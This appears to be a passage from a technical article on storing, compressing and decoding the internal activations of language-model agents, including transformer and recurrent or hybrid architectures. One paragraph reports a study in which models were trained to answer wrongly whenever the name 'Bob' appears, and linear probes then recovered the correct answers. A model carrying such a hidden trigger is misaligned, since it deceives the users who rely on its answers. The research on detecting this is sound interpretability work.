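At 1 gibibyte per second, reading the ForageWorld recording takes about 0.2 seconds, and reading the 131-TB recording takes 34 hours. Ridge regression needs only one pass over the data, because the program can add each row's contribution to $H^{\top}H$ and $H^{\top}Y$ as it reads the row. It can then try different values of the penalty $\alpha$ without reading the data again. A nonlinear decoder usually needs many passes, and ten passes over the 131-TB recording would take two weeks.

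Reading time also depends on how the files are arranged. If each layer has its own files, an experimenter can read one of the 80 layers, which is 1.6 TB, in about 25 minutes. If the files store all the layers of each token together, extracting one layer could take nearly as long as reading everything.

### The price of storage

Storage prices depend on the provider and on how quickly the data must be available. The table uses an illustrative round figure of $20 per terabyte per month, so its costs are useful mainly for comparing the recordings.

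| Recording | Size | Cost per month at $20 per TB |
|---|---|---|
| ForageWorld agent, 100,000 steps | 205 MB | Less than 1 cent |
| Llama 3.1 70B, residual stream, 100,000 tokens | 131 GB | $3 |
| The same text, all attention weights | 51 TB | $1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, residual stream, 100,000 steps of 1,000 tokens | 131 TB | $2,600 |
| Thirty such episodes | 3.9 PB | $79,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 22.5 PB | $450,000 |
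| Gemma Scope 2 | 110 PB | $2.2 million |

A university group could probably pay to store one long episode for a few months. Storing thirty would exceed most academic budgets, but not a large AI company's.

Still, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again to reproduce them. They expected this to hold in general, but said that producing activations when needed is better if disk space has a hard limit, the disks are too slow, or the researchers already know exactly which autoencoders they want to train.

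By that calculation, a group that can afford to run the agent should usually be able to afford to store its activations for a while. The comparison assumes that the group will use the stored activations again, but decoding an agent's location would leave most of them unused, because a decoder that takes one row per environment step reads only one token in every 1,000.

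## How can the recording be made smaller?

A transformer's weights and input determine its activations, so an experimenter who keeps the weights and the tokens of an episode can reproduce the activations by running the model again instead of storing them. Other methods store a reduced version of the activations, and the choice of method determines which of a neuroscientist's analyses are still possible.

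### Storing tokens and running the model again

A text of 100,000 tokens takes 400 KB at 4 bytes per token, while the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B for that text takes 131 GB. Rerunning the model on the saved text doesn't require the environment, because the text already includes the agent's observations. It is also faster than the first run, because the agent had to write its tokens one at a time, while the model can process many tokens of an existing text in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at 3 to 5 times in practice.

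For a model with $P$ weights, $L$ layers and vectors of width $d$, processing $N$ tokens takes roughly

$$2PN + 2N^2dL$$

operations. The first term counts one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token. The second is the cost of attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones in every layer and then averages their values. For Llama 3.1 70B and 100,000 tokens, the two terms are about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{16}$, or $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ in total. Hardware that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in 68 seconds. An experimenter who needs only layer 40 can stop the run there and save half the time.

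Rerunning the 100-million-token episode would take about 19 hours if it consisted of 1,000 separate contexts of 100,000 tokens, compared with 34 hours to read the stored recording from disk. The rerun would also cost less than a month of storage, which is roughly $2,600, unless the hardware costs more than about $138 an hour. Lieberum and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for Gemma Scope, so the better choice must depend heavily on prices and on how efficiently the model runs. According to *vllm lens*, an online post about recording software, tools built on the Transformers library are about 10 times slower than vLLM, a program designed to run models fast. A tenfold slowdown would lengthen the rerun from 19 hours to eight days.

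When recomputation works, researchers can still run every analysis. For example, they can decode a variable that nobody thought of during the episode, or change an activation at step 500 and see whether the agent's next move changes.

### When the second run differs from the first

Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a + b) + c$ can differ slightly from $a + (b + c)$. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many other texts the server is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters always chose its most likely token, yet produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input. Once two runs differ in one token, all later tokens can differ too. Rerunning the model on stored tokens avoids this problem because the text is fixed, so only small differences in the activations remain.

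These differences can be larger in models with experts, such as Kimi K3. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place in a layer's selection, a rounding error can decide which of them processes the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers had a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters solve 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same tokens through different software. About 10% of the expert selections changed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

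Their remedy is to store the selections during the first run and impose them on the second. This halved the divergence between the two runs' predictions, bringing it nearly to the level of a model without experts. For Kimi K3, the selections would take about 3 KB per token at 2 bytes each, which is over 700 times the size of the token but about 1/450 the size of the residual stream.

The remaining differences should have little effect on a location decoder fitted to thousands of steps. They matter more if the experimenter wants to explain a single close decision, since the recomputed activations may lead to a different move from the one the agent made.

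The experimenter also has to store the exact tokens the model sampled. Suppose the model wrote "north" as two tokens, "nor" and "th". If the log contains only the text, the software may convert "north" into a single token, and the second run will then have different activations. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, avoids this by keeping the sampled tokens.

Activations are harder to reproduce when software edits the model's context. Some agent software deletes the model's reasoning after each move to save space. The reasoning at step 10 influenced that step's move, but the model could no longer attend to it at step 11, so a single pass over the complete text would give the wrong activations. When the context is full, the software may drop old tokens but keep the cached keys and values of the rest. Those vectors still contain information from the dropped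 tokens, so a run on the remaining text would not reproduce them. The log therefore has to include every edit and show which cached vectors the software reused.

### Keeping fewer layers, tokens and time steps

An experimenter who knows which layer and token matter can save the activations from only that layer and token at each environment step. For Llama 3.1 70B, this takes 16 KB per step, or 1.6 GB for 100,000 steps. The full recording is 80,000 times larger, since it covers 80 layers and 1,000 tokens per step. The reduced table has the same form as the one from ForageWorld, with one row per step but 8,192 columns instead of 512, so location decoding works at any time offset.

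If decoding fails, however, the recording can't show whether the location was in another layer or at an earlier token. Keeping the tokens as well takes only another 400 MB and makes it possible to check later.

Saving every tenth step makes the recording another ten times smaller. The agent's location changes slowly, so a decoder loses less than 90% of the useful information. If the agent takes about 50 steps to reach a substantially different place, the recording still has five rows for every 50 steps.

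Brief events are much more likely to be missed. If a predator is in view for three steps, a recording of every tenth step has only a 30% chance of including any of them. A pattern of activity that repeats every ten steps would appear constant. Researchers could still estimate how the recorded activity changes over ten steps, but not from one step to the next.

A compromise is to record every step around chosen events and fewer steps elsewhere. In ForageWorld, for example, recording each of the 50 steps before an agent eats at a familiar food patch would show when information about the patch becomes decodable. The experimenter would also need to record every step in some stretches when the agent did not return to a patch, for comparison.

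### Fewer bits per number

The recording takes half the space if each number is stored in 2 bytes instead of 4. This loses nothing if the model already computes its activations with 2 bytes. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used 16-bit activations from Llama 3.1 8B to train sparse autoencoders, and reports that this saved memory without reducing accuracy.

Reducing each number to 1 byte leaves 256 possible values, and the extreme units in the residual stream then become a problem. If one unit reaches 20 times the size of any other and all units share the same range, the others can use only about 13 of the 256 values. At 4 bits per number, they could use only one or two. Giving each unit its own range avoids this, and so does rotating the activations before rounding them, as in QuaRot.

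Moderate rounding should have little effect on linear decoding, because a decoder combines thousands of units and their rounding errors largely cancel out. It also preserves tuning curves if each unit has a suitable range. Rounding most affects analyses of small changes between successive steps, because the rounding error can be larger than the change.

### Random projection

Another way to shrink a vector is to multiply it by a fixed random matrix with fewer rows than the vector has entries. A matrix with 512 rows reduces each vector from 8,192 numbers to 512, a factor of 16. The experimenter doesn't have to store the matrix, because a random-number generator can reproduce it from the same seed.

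This works because random projections approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). With suitable scaling, projecting to $k$ numbers typically gives a relative error in distance of about $1/\sqrt{2k}$, or 3% for $k = 512$. Karvonen and colleagues use the method to check whether a company is running a model as advertised. The company sends short projections of its activations, and the customer compares them with projections from a trusted copy. Two output tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly whether the company had reduced the model's weights to 4 bits.

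Analyses that depend on distances therefore still work on the projected recording, such as testing whether the agent's activity is similar each time it returns to the same lake. Tuning curves for single units can't be recovered from it, because every projected number mixes all 8,192 units.

How well location can be decoded after the projection depends on the other signals in the vector. If the activations vary mainly in a few hundred directions, 512 projections preserve almost everything a linear decoder can use. If location is a faint signal among thousands of stronger, independent ones, the projection mixes them and the decoder can no longer separate them. An experimenter can test this by saving some full vectors and comparing the decoder's accuracy with and without the projection.

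### Storing sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can also compress a recording, because the experimenter needs to store only which features were active and how strongly. For Llama 3.1 8B, a full vector takes 8,192 bytes at 2 bytes per number. If 32 of about 130,000 features are active, and each needs 3 bytes for its index and 2 for its strength, the record takes 160 bytes.

The reconstruction is far from perfect. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 active features on average, their best one explained 72% of the variance in the activations. The other 28% may include the agent's location, and someone who stored only the features can't check.

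Long episodes add another source of error. He and colleagues trained their autoencoders on texts of at most 1,024 tokens. On texts of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. They also tested the autoencoders on an instruction-tuned version of the model, which is closer to what an agent would use, and found no significant loss except in the last layer.

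Tuning curves may even be better for features than for single units, because a feature's direction comes from the data, whereas a single unit of the residual stream may be a fairly arbitrary axis. Decoding works only for variables that the features capture. The method is poorly suited to studying the exact path of the activations over time, because the error in each reconstructed vector may change from step to step.

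### Training on a smaller buffer

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Koriagin and colleagues mainly studied how many activations a researcher needs to store to train such an autoencoder. They fixed the total amount of training and varied the number of unique activations, from giving the autoencoder a new activation every time to training it on 128 passes through a small stored set, or buffer.

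Autoencoder quality rose steeply as the buffer of stored activations grew, then levelled off. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on 1.28 billion examples, came within 0.005 of the best explained variance when those examples were 20 million unique activations replayed 64 times. This reduced the storage from 9.54 tebibytes to 152.6 gibibytes. Larger autoencoders needed more unique activations, and one with about 130,000 features needed 160 million, one eighth of the full 1.28 billion. Quality levelled off in the same way in other layers, in Qwen models, and on mathematical text and computer code. However, the main experiments used a single training run per setting.

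Replay can't supply a feature that is missing from the buffer. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ at each token, and the tokens are independent, a buffer of $U$ tokens misses it with probability

$$(1-p)^U$$

A feature that appears on average once in 10 million tokens would be absent from a buffer of 20 million tokens about 14% of the time. The risk is greater for an agent because successive tokens in an episode are strongly correlated, so 20 million tokens from one long walk vary much less than the same number from unrelated web pages.

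*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the match between features from separate training runs kept improving substantially with more activations, unlike measures of how well an autoencoder functions. Two autoencoders could therefore reconstruct activations equally well but divide them into different features, which is a reason for caution in treating a feature like a neuron.

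### Does replay help when order matters?

Koriagin and colleagues' autoencoders treat every activation as a separate example, and the researchers note that they did not test objectives that involve several tokens. Neuroscientists often need the activations in sequence, because a shuffled buffer of activations can't show how long a memory lasts, whether one feature becomes active before another, or whether the network's state returns to the same loop.

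Fitting a location decoder doesn't require the rows to be in order, as long as each one comes with the right location. But replay adds no information to ridge regression. Going through the same data $E$ times gives

$$(E H^{\top}H + \alpha I)^{-1} E H^{\top}Y = \left(H^{\top}H + \tfrac{\alpha}{E} I\right)^{-1} H^{\top}Y$$

which is the solution for a single pass with a penalty $E$ times smaller. The experimenter could have changed the penalty directly.

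Replay is still useful for building the autoencoder. An experimenter could train it on a shuffled buffer from many episodes, then apply it to every step of a new episode and store the active features in order. This preserves the sequence, but the new episode's recording is smaller because the features are sparse, not because of replay.

### Processing activations as the model runs

In Llama Scope, He and colleagues trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B without storing a training set of activations. The language model processed text and filled a temporary buffer with activations, and the autoencoder took random batches from it. When half the buffer had been used, the language model refilled it and the software reshuffled it.

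With this method, a single A100 graphics processor was enough to train an autoencoder on the 8-billion-parameter model. Saving the activations first would have required about 2 TB of storage and a disk that could deliver at least 500 MB per second. However, training two autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer meant generating the same activations twice.

Similarly, a location decoder that has already been fitted can run alongside the agent and store only its two estimated coordinates, which take 800 KB for 100,000 steps. This is enough to plot the agent's estimated location and how the decoder's error changes over time. But if researchers later want to decode something else, such as the distance to the nearest predator, they can't do so from this recording. A failure is also hard to diagnose without the activations.

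Ridge regression offers more flexibility. It needs only the running sums $H^{\top}H$ and $H^{\top}Y$ and the column averages, so the software can discard the activations after each step. For one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, $H^{\top}H$ takes about 540 MB at 8 bytes per number, however many episodes the agent completes. Even the error on test data is available from a second set of sums, collected in separate episodes:

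$$\lVert Y - HA^{\top}\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(Y^{\top}Y) - 2\operatorname{tr}(A H^{\top}Y) + \operatorname{tr}(A H^{\top}H A^{\top})$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $H$ and $Y$ have their training averages subtracted. Each time offset needs its own $H^{\top}Y$, which is small. For an offset of 50 steps into the future, the software must keep the last 50 vectors until it knows where the agent went. The sums are enough for any linear decoder of the chosen variables, but not for nonlinear decoders, new variables or the path of the activity over time.

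The table compares the options for an agent that runs on Llama 3.1 70B for 100,000 steps and uses 1,000 tokens per step. All options except the first two keep data from one layer and one token per step. The row for sparse features assumes an autoencoder with the settings described above.

| What the experimenter keeps | Size | Tuning curves of units | Decoding a variable chosen later | Events lasting a few steps |
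|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at all layers and tokens | 131 TB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens, for a second run | 400 MB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full vectors | 1.6 GB | In that layer | From that vector | Yes |
| Full vectors, every tenth step | 164 MB | In that layer | From that vector | Often missed |
| 512 random projections | 102 MB | No | Possibly less accurate | Yes |
| 32 sparse features | 16 MB | Of features only | If the features capture it | Yes |
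| Output of a fixed location decoder | 0.8 MB | No | No | Only if they affect the output |

For most studies, it is probably best to keep the tokens, along with full vectors from a few promising places in the model. Researchers can then analyze the vectors quickly and rerun the model on the tokens when the vectors are not enough.

### Access to the model's internals

All these methods require access to the activations while the model runs. Researchers without enough hardware to run a model can sometimes use one that runs elsewhere. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-part system for this. NNsight is a software package for writing experiments, such as reading layer 40 or changing three of its units. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service that runs the experiments on a shared copy of the model. The server runs the researcher's operations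 between the model's own and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

This arrangement suits decoding because a researcher could compute the sums for ridge regression on the server and download a few hundred megabytes instead of terabytes of activations. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models up to Llama 3.1 405B, as well as GPT-OSS-20B, which Arghal and colleagues studied. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator, while anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF describes the service as a way to share models among many users whose tasks may last only a fraction of a second, so a run of many hours might be a poor fit.

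Hardware has influenced which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Much stronger open models were available by then. Since that 2024 survey, the largest open models have become even harder to run. At 1 byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 2.8 TB of accelerator memory.

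Outsiders can't record from a model unless its weights are open or its owner grants access. NDIF points out that commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users send inputs and receive outputs, but not observe the computation in between. Gurnee and colleagues could study Claude 3.5 Haiku because they worked at Anthropic, which owns it.

Storing the tokens doesn't avoid this restriction, because recomputing the activations requires the weights. An outsider could give a closed agent's transcript to an open model and record that model's activations. A decoder might well recover the agent's location from them, but this would show only that the open model can compute the location from the text.

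## Would recurrent or hybrid language models remove the obstacles?

Many large models released in 2025 and 2026, including Kimi K3, combine attention with layers that carry matrices from token to token. These matrices stay the same size and change with each new input, so an experimenter might hope to treat them like the hidden state of the ForageWorld agent.

### A state that each token rewrites

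Ordinary attention stores a separate key and value for every token. Linear attention adds them all into one matrix per head. *PACE* (2026), a paper on compressing such matrices, writes the update as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value at token $t$. The head then applies the matrix to the current query $q_t$ to get its output, $o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$. If the query equals one stored key of length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the output is exactly the value stored with that key. No more than 128 vectors of 128 numbers can all be at right angles, so a head with keys of that size can hold at most 128 values before they start to interfere.

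Suppose a model stores the agent's location under a key $k$, first as $v_A$ and later as $v_B$. Plain linear attention only ever adds, so the query $k$ returns $v_A + v_B$. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025), which introduces a recurrent language model, names this build-up of old contents as a weakness of linear attention. One remedy is to shrink the old state a little at every token. Another, the delta rule, is to look up what the state already returns for the key and write only the difference. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used design, does both:

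$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + k_t u_t^{\top}, \qquad u_t = \beta_t\,(v_t - a_t S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t)$$

With no decay ($a_t = 1$) and full write strength ($\beta_t = 1$), the model writes $v_B - v_A$, and the query then returns $v_B$ alone. The new location has replaced the old one, as it would in a recurrent agent's hidden state, whereas a transformer's cache would keep both.

Mamba comes from a different tradition, that of state-space models, but its update is similar. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write it for one layer as

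$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input, $s_t$ its state and $y_t$ its output. The model computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, so it can keep more of the old state at some tokens than at others, much as a gated recurrent unit does with its update gate.

### Large models mix recurrence with attention

Qwen's 2026 model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lists 60 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same ratio with Kimi Delta Attention, a variant in which each row of the matrix decays at its own rate. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 108-layer model that combines Mamba with attention and has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. NVIDIA had already used this design for the 120-billion-parameter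 *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and kept it in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Earlier hybrids from 2025 include MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear, all of which *SpectralShift* (2026) cites as adopters of linear attention.

Developers build hybrids mainly for efficiency, since fewer attention layers mean a smaller cache. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra has up to about six times the throughput of comparable open models. Purely recurrent language models are easier to interpret in principle because they have no cache, but those in the studies below have at most about 7 billion parameters.

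### Recurrence over tokens and over depth

A language model can be recurrent without having a state that an experimenter can follow over time. Mozer and colleagues classify designs by whether the repeated computation runs over tokens, depth or both, and by how many tokens the model reads per repetition.

A looped transformer, such as Ouro (2025), is recurrent over depth. It sends each token through the same layers several times, so 24 layers looped four times give a depth of 96 layers. Looping raises the limit on step-by-step updates but doesn't remove it, because each new state still has to appear at a greater depth than the previous one. An experimenter gets a series of vectors at each token and could search for fixed points across the loops, since every loop applies the same function. But the loops at one token end before the next token begins, and only the growing cache connects the two.

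Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are recurrent over tokens. Each recurrent layer has a fixed-size state after every token, as the decoding recipe requires. Block-recurrent transformers pass on a state only after a whole block of tokens, so several short environment steps might share one state.

Latent-reasoning models, such as COCONUT, are recurrent over both depth and sequence position. The model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, instead of a sampled token, and can do this several times before it reads another token. A vector can return far more information to the lower layers than a single sampled token can. However, the model can still attend to earlier vectors, so the vector it feeds back isn't its only memory. This kind of reasoning also leaves no text for the experimenter to read.

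### Updates that are linear in the state

In a gated recurrent unit, the gates depend on the previous hidden state as well as the current input. In Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, the matrix that multiplies a layer's old state depends only on the layer's input. This makes the update linear in the state, and two updates in a row then combine into one of the same form. Writing $b_t$ for $B_t x_t$,

$$s_2 = A_2(A_1 s_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,s_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

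The software can compute both brackets without knowing $s_0$, so it can join longer and longer stretches of text in parallel during training. This is a major practical advantage over older recurrent networks. But Li and colleagues' transformers used the same shortcut to track rearranged objects, which suggests that these models may not gain much over a transformer.

Mozer and colleagues, citing a proof by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, write that state-space models with linear updates are no more expressive than ordinary transformers. The problem is which matrices the model can use. Suppose a state holds two numbers, one for each of two boxes, and someone swaps the boxes. Decay can shrink each number but can't exchange them. The delta rule multiplies the state by $I - \beta k k^{\top}$, and with $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ this gives

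$$\beta = 1:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the two numbers become equal, so the model can no longer tell the boxes apart. At $\beta = 2$ it swaps them. The matrix for the swap has a negative eigenvalue, and Mozer and colleagues single out DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues as a design that goes beyond an ordinary transformer but can still be trained in parallel. DeltaProduct makes several updates per token, which helps when one token stands for more than one swap.

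Some models that use the delta rule lack this ability. According to third-party documentation, paiml's *Qwen3.5 Hybrid Attention Architecture*, Qwen3.5 computes $\beta$ with a function whose output stays between 0 and 1, so a single update can't make a swap. However, Mozer and colleagues report that combining Gated DeltaNet with attention is more powerful than using either alone, in theory and in practice, so a hybrid may be able to do things its recurrent layers can't do by themselves.

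The restriction matters less for tracking an agent's location. If north is constant, the location is the sum of the moves, which a linear update can maintain exactly if there is no decay. But even with a decay factor of 0.99 per token, a move would lose more than half its weight within one environment step if the agent uses 100 tokens per step.

Linearity also simplifies fixed-point analysis, perhaps too much. If a layer's input stays constant and all eigenvalues of $A$ are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the layer has exactly one fixed point, $(I - A)^{-1}b$, so it could not on its own have the eight separate stable points of Sussillo and Barak's memory network.

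### Transformer methods on recurrent models

In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) applied three methods developed on transformers to the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV.

In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. The vector is the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour, such as hallucination, and answers that don't. Steering worked about as well in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters as in BTLM, a transformer of similar size. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and some behaviours hardly changed in either.

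Paulo and colleagues then computed the same average difference for the recurrent state and added that instead, which also changed the models' behaviour. When they asked the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 for a story about dogs, adding a "use French" vector to the state once, just before the reply, was enough to get a story in French. Steering through the residual stream means adding the vector at every token. Steering both the state and the residual stream had slightly more effect than steering one, but less than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

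The tuned lens also worked on the recurrent models. It fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's next token from the residual stream. In Mamba and RWKV-4, its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

For the last test, the researchers trained Mamba and BTLM to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They fitted linear probes for the correct answer on easy questions containing "Alice", then tested them on hard questions containing "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a logistic regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. The probes read the residual stream, so their success shows that a recurrent language model's residual stream behaves much like a transformer's, but not whether the recurrent state can be decoded.

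### Recall in transformers and recurrent models

Recurrent models can't go back to an earlier token, but one comparison found no consistent difference between their recall and that of transformers. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested four transformers alongside Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma. Each model read a sequence in which one token was repeated several times among random tokens, and the study measured the probabilities it assigned to the next token after the last repetition. All seven models gave higher probability to tokens that had followed the repeated token earlier. Whether early or late occurrences had more influence varied from model to model, but not consistently by architecture.

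A harder test did show a difference. The prompt contained five short sequences, separated by about 200 random tokens, that shared a middle token but had different first and last tokens. Given the first two tokens of one sequence, the model had to predict the third. The transformers and RecurrentGemma mostly gave the correct token the highest probability. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for sequences near the end of the prompt. RecurrentGemma is a hybrid with attention over the last 2,048 tokens, which covers the whole prompt. The result is therefore consistent with a difference between models with and without attention, but seven models are too few to establish one.

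The recurrent models' recall depended heavily on a small part of the network. Removing the 10% of channels that contributed most to recall in the first test reduced recall by 90% to 97%. Removing the same number of random channels reduced it by 39% to 59%. These experiments measured behaviour and its causes, but did not decode what the state contained.

### Decoding from the state itself

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) ran sentences through a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and trained a small neural network to classify each sentence from the final state. When the task was to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, the classifier produced the same label for all 1,043 test sentences. Classifiers trained on the layer's output instead did better than chance. The state vectors for unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999,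 so Wagh and Singh conclude that the classifier's input was effectively constant.

That can't be the whole explanation, because in a single run the same kind of classifier distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 79.0% accuracy using the final state. The two classes are almost equally common, so a classifier given a constant input would score about 50%. The states probably share one large component and differ in small ones. The ridge decoder for ForageWorld removes such a shared component by subtracting each column's average before fitting. Wagh and Singh also averaged the state over one of its two dimensions, which could have discarded some of the information. Their result is a good reason to rescale the state carefully, but only weak evidence that the state contains no information.

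Wang and Reid had more success with a method that needs no labels. They measured how a small change in a layer's state affects the final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 texts. They used the resulting matrix to rank the words that a given state would make the model more likely to produce. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how highly this ranking placed words that the model needed for an intermediate step.

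In Mamba-2, the state scored higher than the residual stream on all six kinds of task. On questions that require several steps of recall, the state scored 0.557, the residual stream scored 0.475, and the two combined scored 0.679. Scrambling the state's coordinates before combining the two lowered the combined score to 0.431, so the gain did not come simply from having more numbers.

One example comes close to what neuroscientists look for in a recurrent network. The model had to name what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In the state of layer 28, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer over the words "its northern border", then returned at the last token. An experimenter who read only the residual stream might have thought that the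 model had lost the city. Wang and Reid also give a counterexample. On a question about birthstones, the month "May" never entered the state's top 100, although the model answered correctly.

They also had models read lists of 80 words. Near the end of a list, about seven earlier words were among the top five in some layer's state in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, compared with about two in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer. Pythia can look up the other words in its cache, so the lower count does not mean that it remembers less.

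Changing the state gave less consistent results. In Mamba-3, replacing one concept with another in the state alone produced the intended new answer to 16 of 90 two-step questions. Replacing it in both the state and the residual stream produced the intended answer to none of them.

These studies concern words and sentences. None of them decodes an agent's location from a recurrent language model over the course of an episode, although the method used for ForageWorld would apply with few changes.

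### The size of the state

A recurrent layer with 32 heads and a 128-by-128 matrix in each head has a state of 524,288 numbers. That is about 1,000 times the size of the ForageWorld agent's hidden state and 64 times that of a residual stream vector of width 8,192. The largest hybrids have even larger states. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 64 such matrices, or 1,048,576 numbers, and each Mamba layer in Nemotron 3 Ultra has a state of 2,097,152 numbers. In both models, the layer's state is 256 times the size of the residual stream vector.

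The recurrent state is smaller than a long cache. The 45 recurrent layers of the Qwen model hold about 47 million numbers in total, as many as the cache of its 15 attention layers holds after 3,072 tokens, and only the cache keeps growing after that. But the final cache is a complete record of its own history, because each new token only adds a row. A token can change every number in the state, so recording its history requires a new copy for every token. At 2 bytes per number, these copies take 94 MB per token, compared with 0.49 MB for the residual stream at all 60 layers. For 100,000 tokens, the totals are 9.4 TB and 49 GB.

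The experimenter can avoid most of this by saving the changes to the state instead of the full state. In the Gated DeltaNet equation, the decay $a_t$, the key $k_t$ and the written value $u_t$ determine the new state from the old one. Together they are 257 numbers per head instead of 16,384, which matches the record size that *LeapQuant* (2026) gives for this design. The record shrinks to about 1.5 MB per token, and replaying the updates recovers the state at any moment, apart from rounding. The changes may also be easier to collect than the full state. *DeltaLog* (2026) reports that writing out the full state takes up a growing share of generation time and proposes delaying this step, so fast software may not have an up-to-date copy at every token.

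Fitting a decoder is harder than storing the data. For one layer of the Qwen model, the matrix $H^{\top}H$ in ridge regression would have about 1.1 trillion entries. Reading the layer's output $o_t$ instead reduces the input to 8,192 numbers, but the output contains only what the current query retrieves. If the model has stored the location under one key and is asking about something else, the output may not contain it. A better compromise might be to learn a fixed query $q$ and a fixed set of weights $w$ for each head, and to predict a coordinate from the sum of the terms

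$$q^{\top} S_t\, w$$

This takes 256 weights per head and coordinate instead of 16,384. It also suits the way the model itself reads the matrix.

### Attention in a hybrid can still look up the past

Suppose a decoder recovers the agent's location at step 500 from a recurrent layer's state at step 600. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers may have carried the location forward, or a lower attention layer could have retrieved it from the cache at step 600 and passed it up to the recurrent layer, which then stored it in its state. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, only the first three layers lie below all the attention layers. Their states avoid this ambiguity, but at that depth the model has had the fewest layers in which to compute anything as complicated as a location.

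When a decoder fails to find information in the state, the result is also ambiguous, because the state may contain instructions for finding the information instead of the information itself. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds this division of labour in hybrid models, where linear attention builds the query and ordinary attention performs the lookup. For example, an agent that needs water might keep only a cue for the last lake it saw in its state, and fetch the lake's location from the cache when it decides to drink.

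Hybrids do make one test easier, because they store the attention cache and the recurrent states separately. An experimenter could let the agent walk to step 600, block attention to everything before step 550, and leave the recurrent states unchanged. If a decoder can still recover the agent's step-500 location from the states at step 600, the recurrent layers probably carried that information past step 550, though they may have received it from attention before then. Resetting the recurrent states and keeping the cache would test whether the cache can preserve the location instead.
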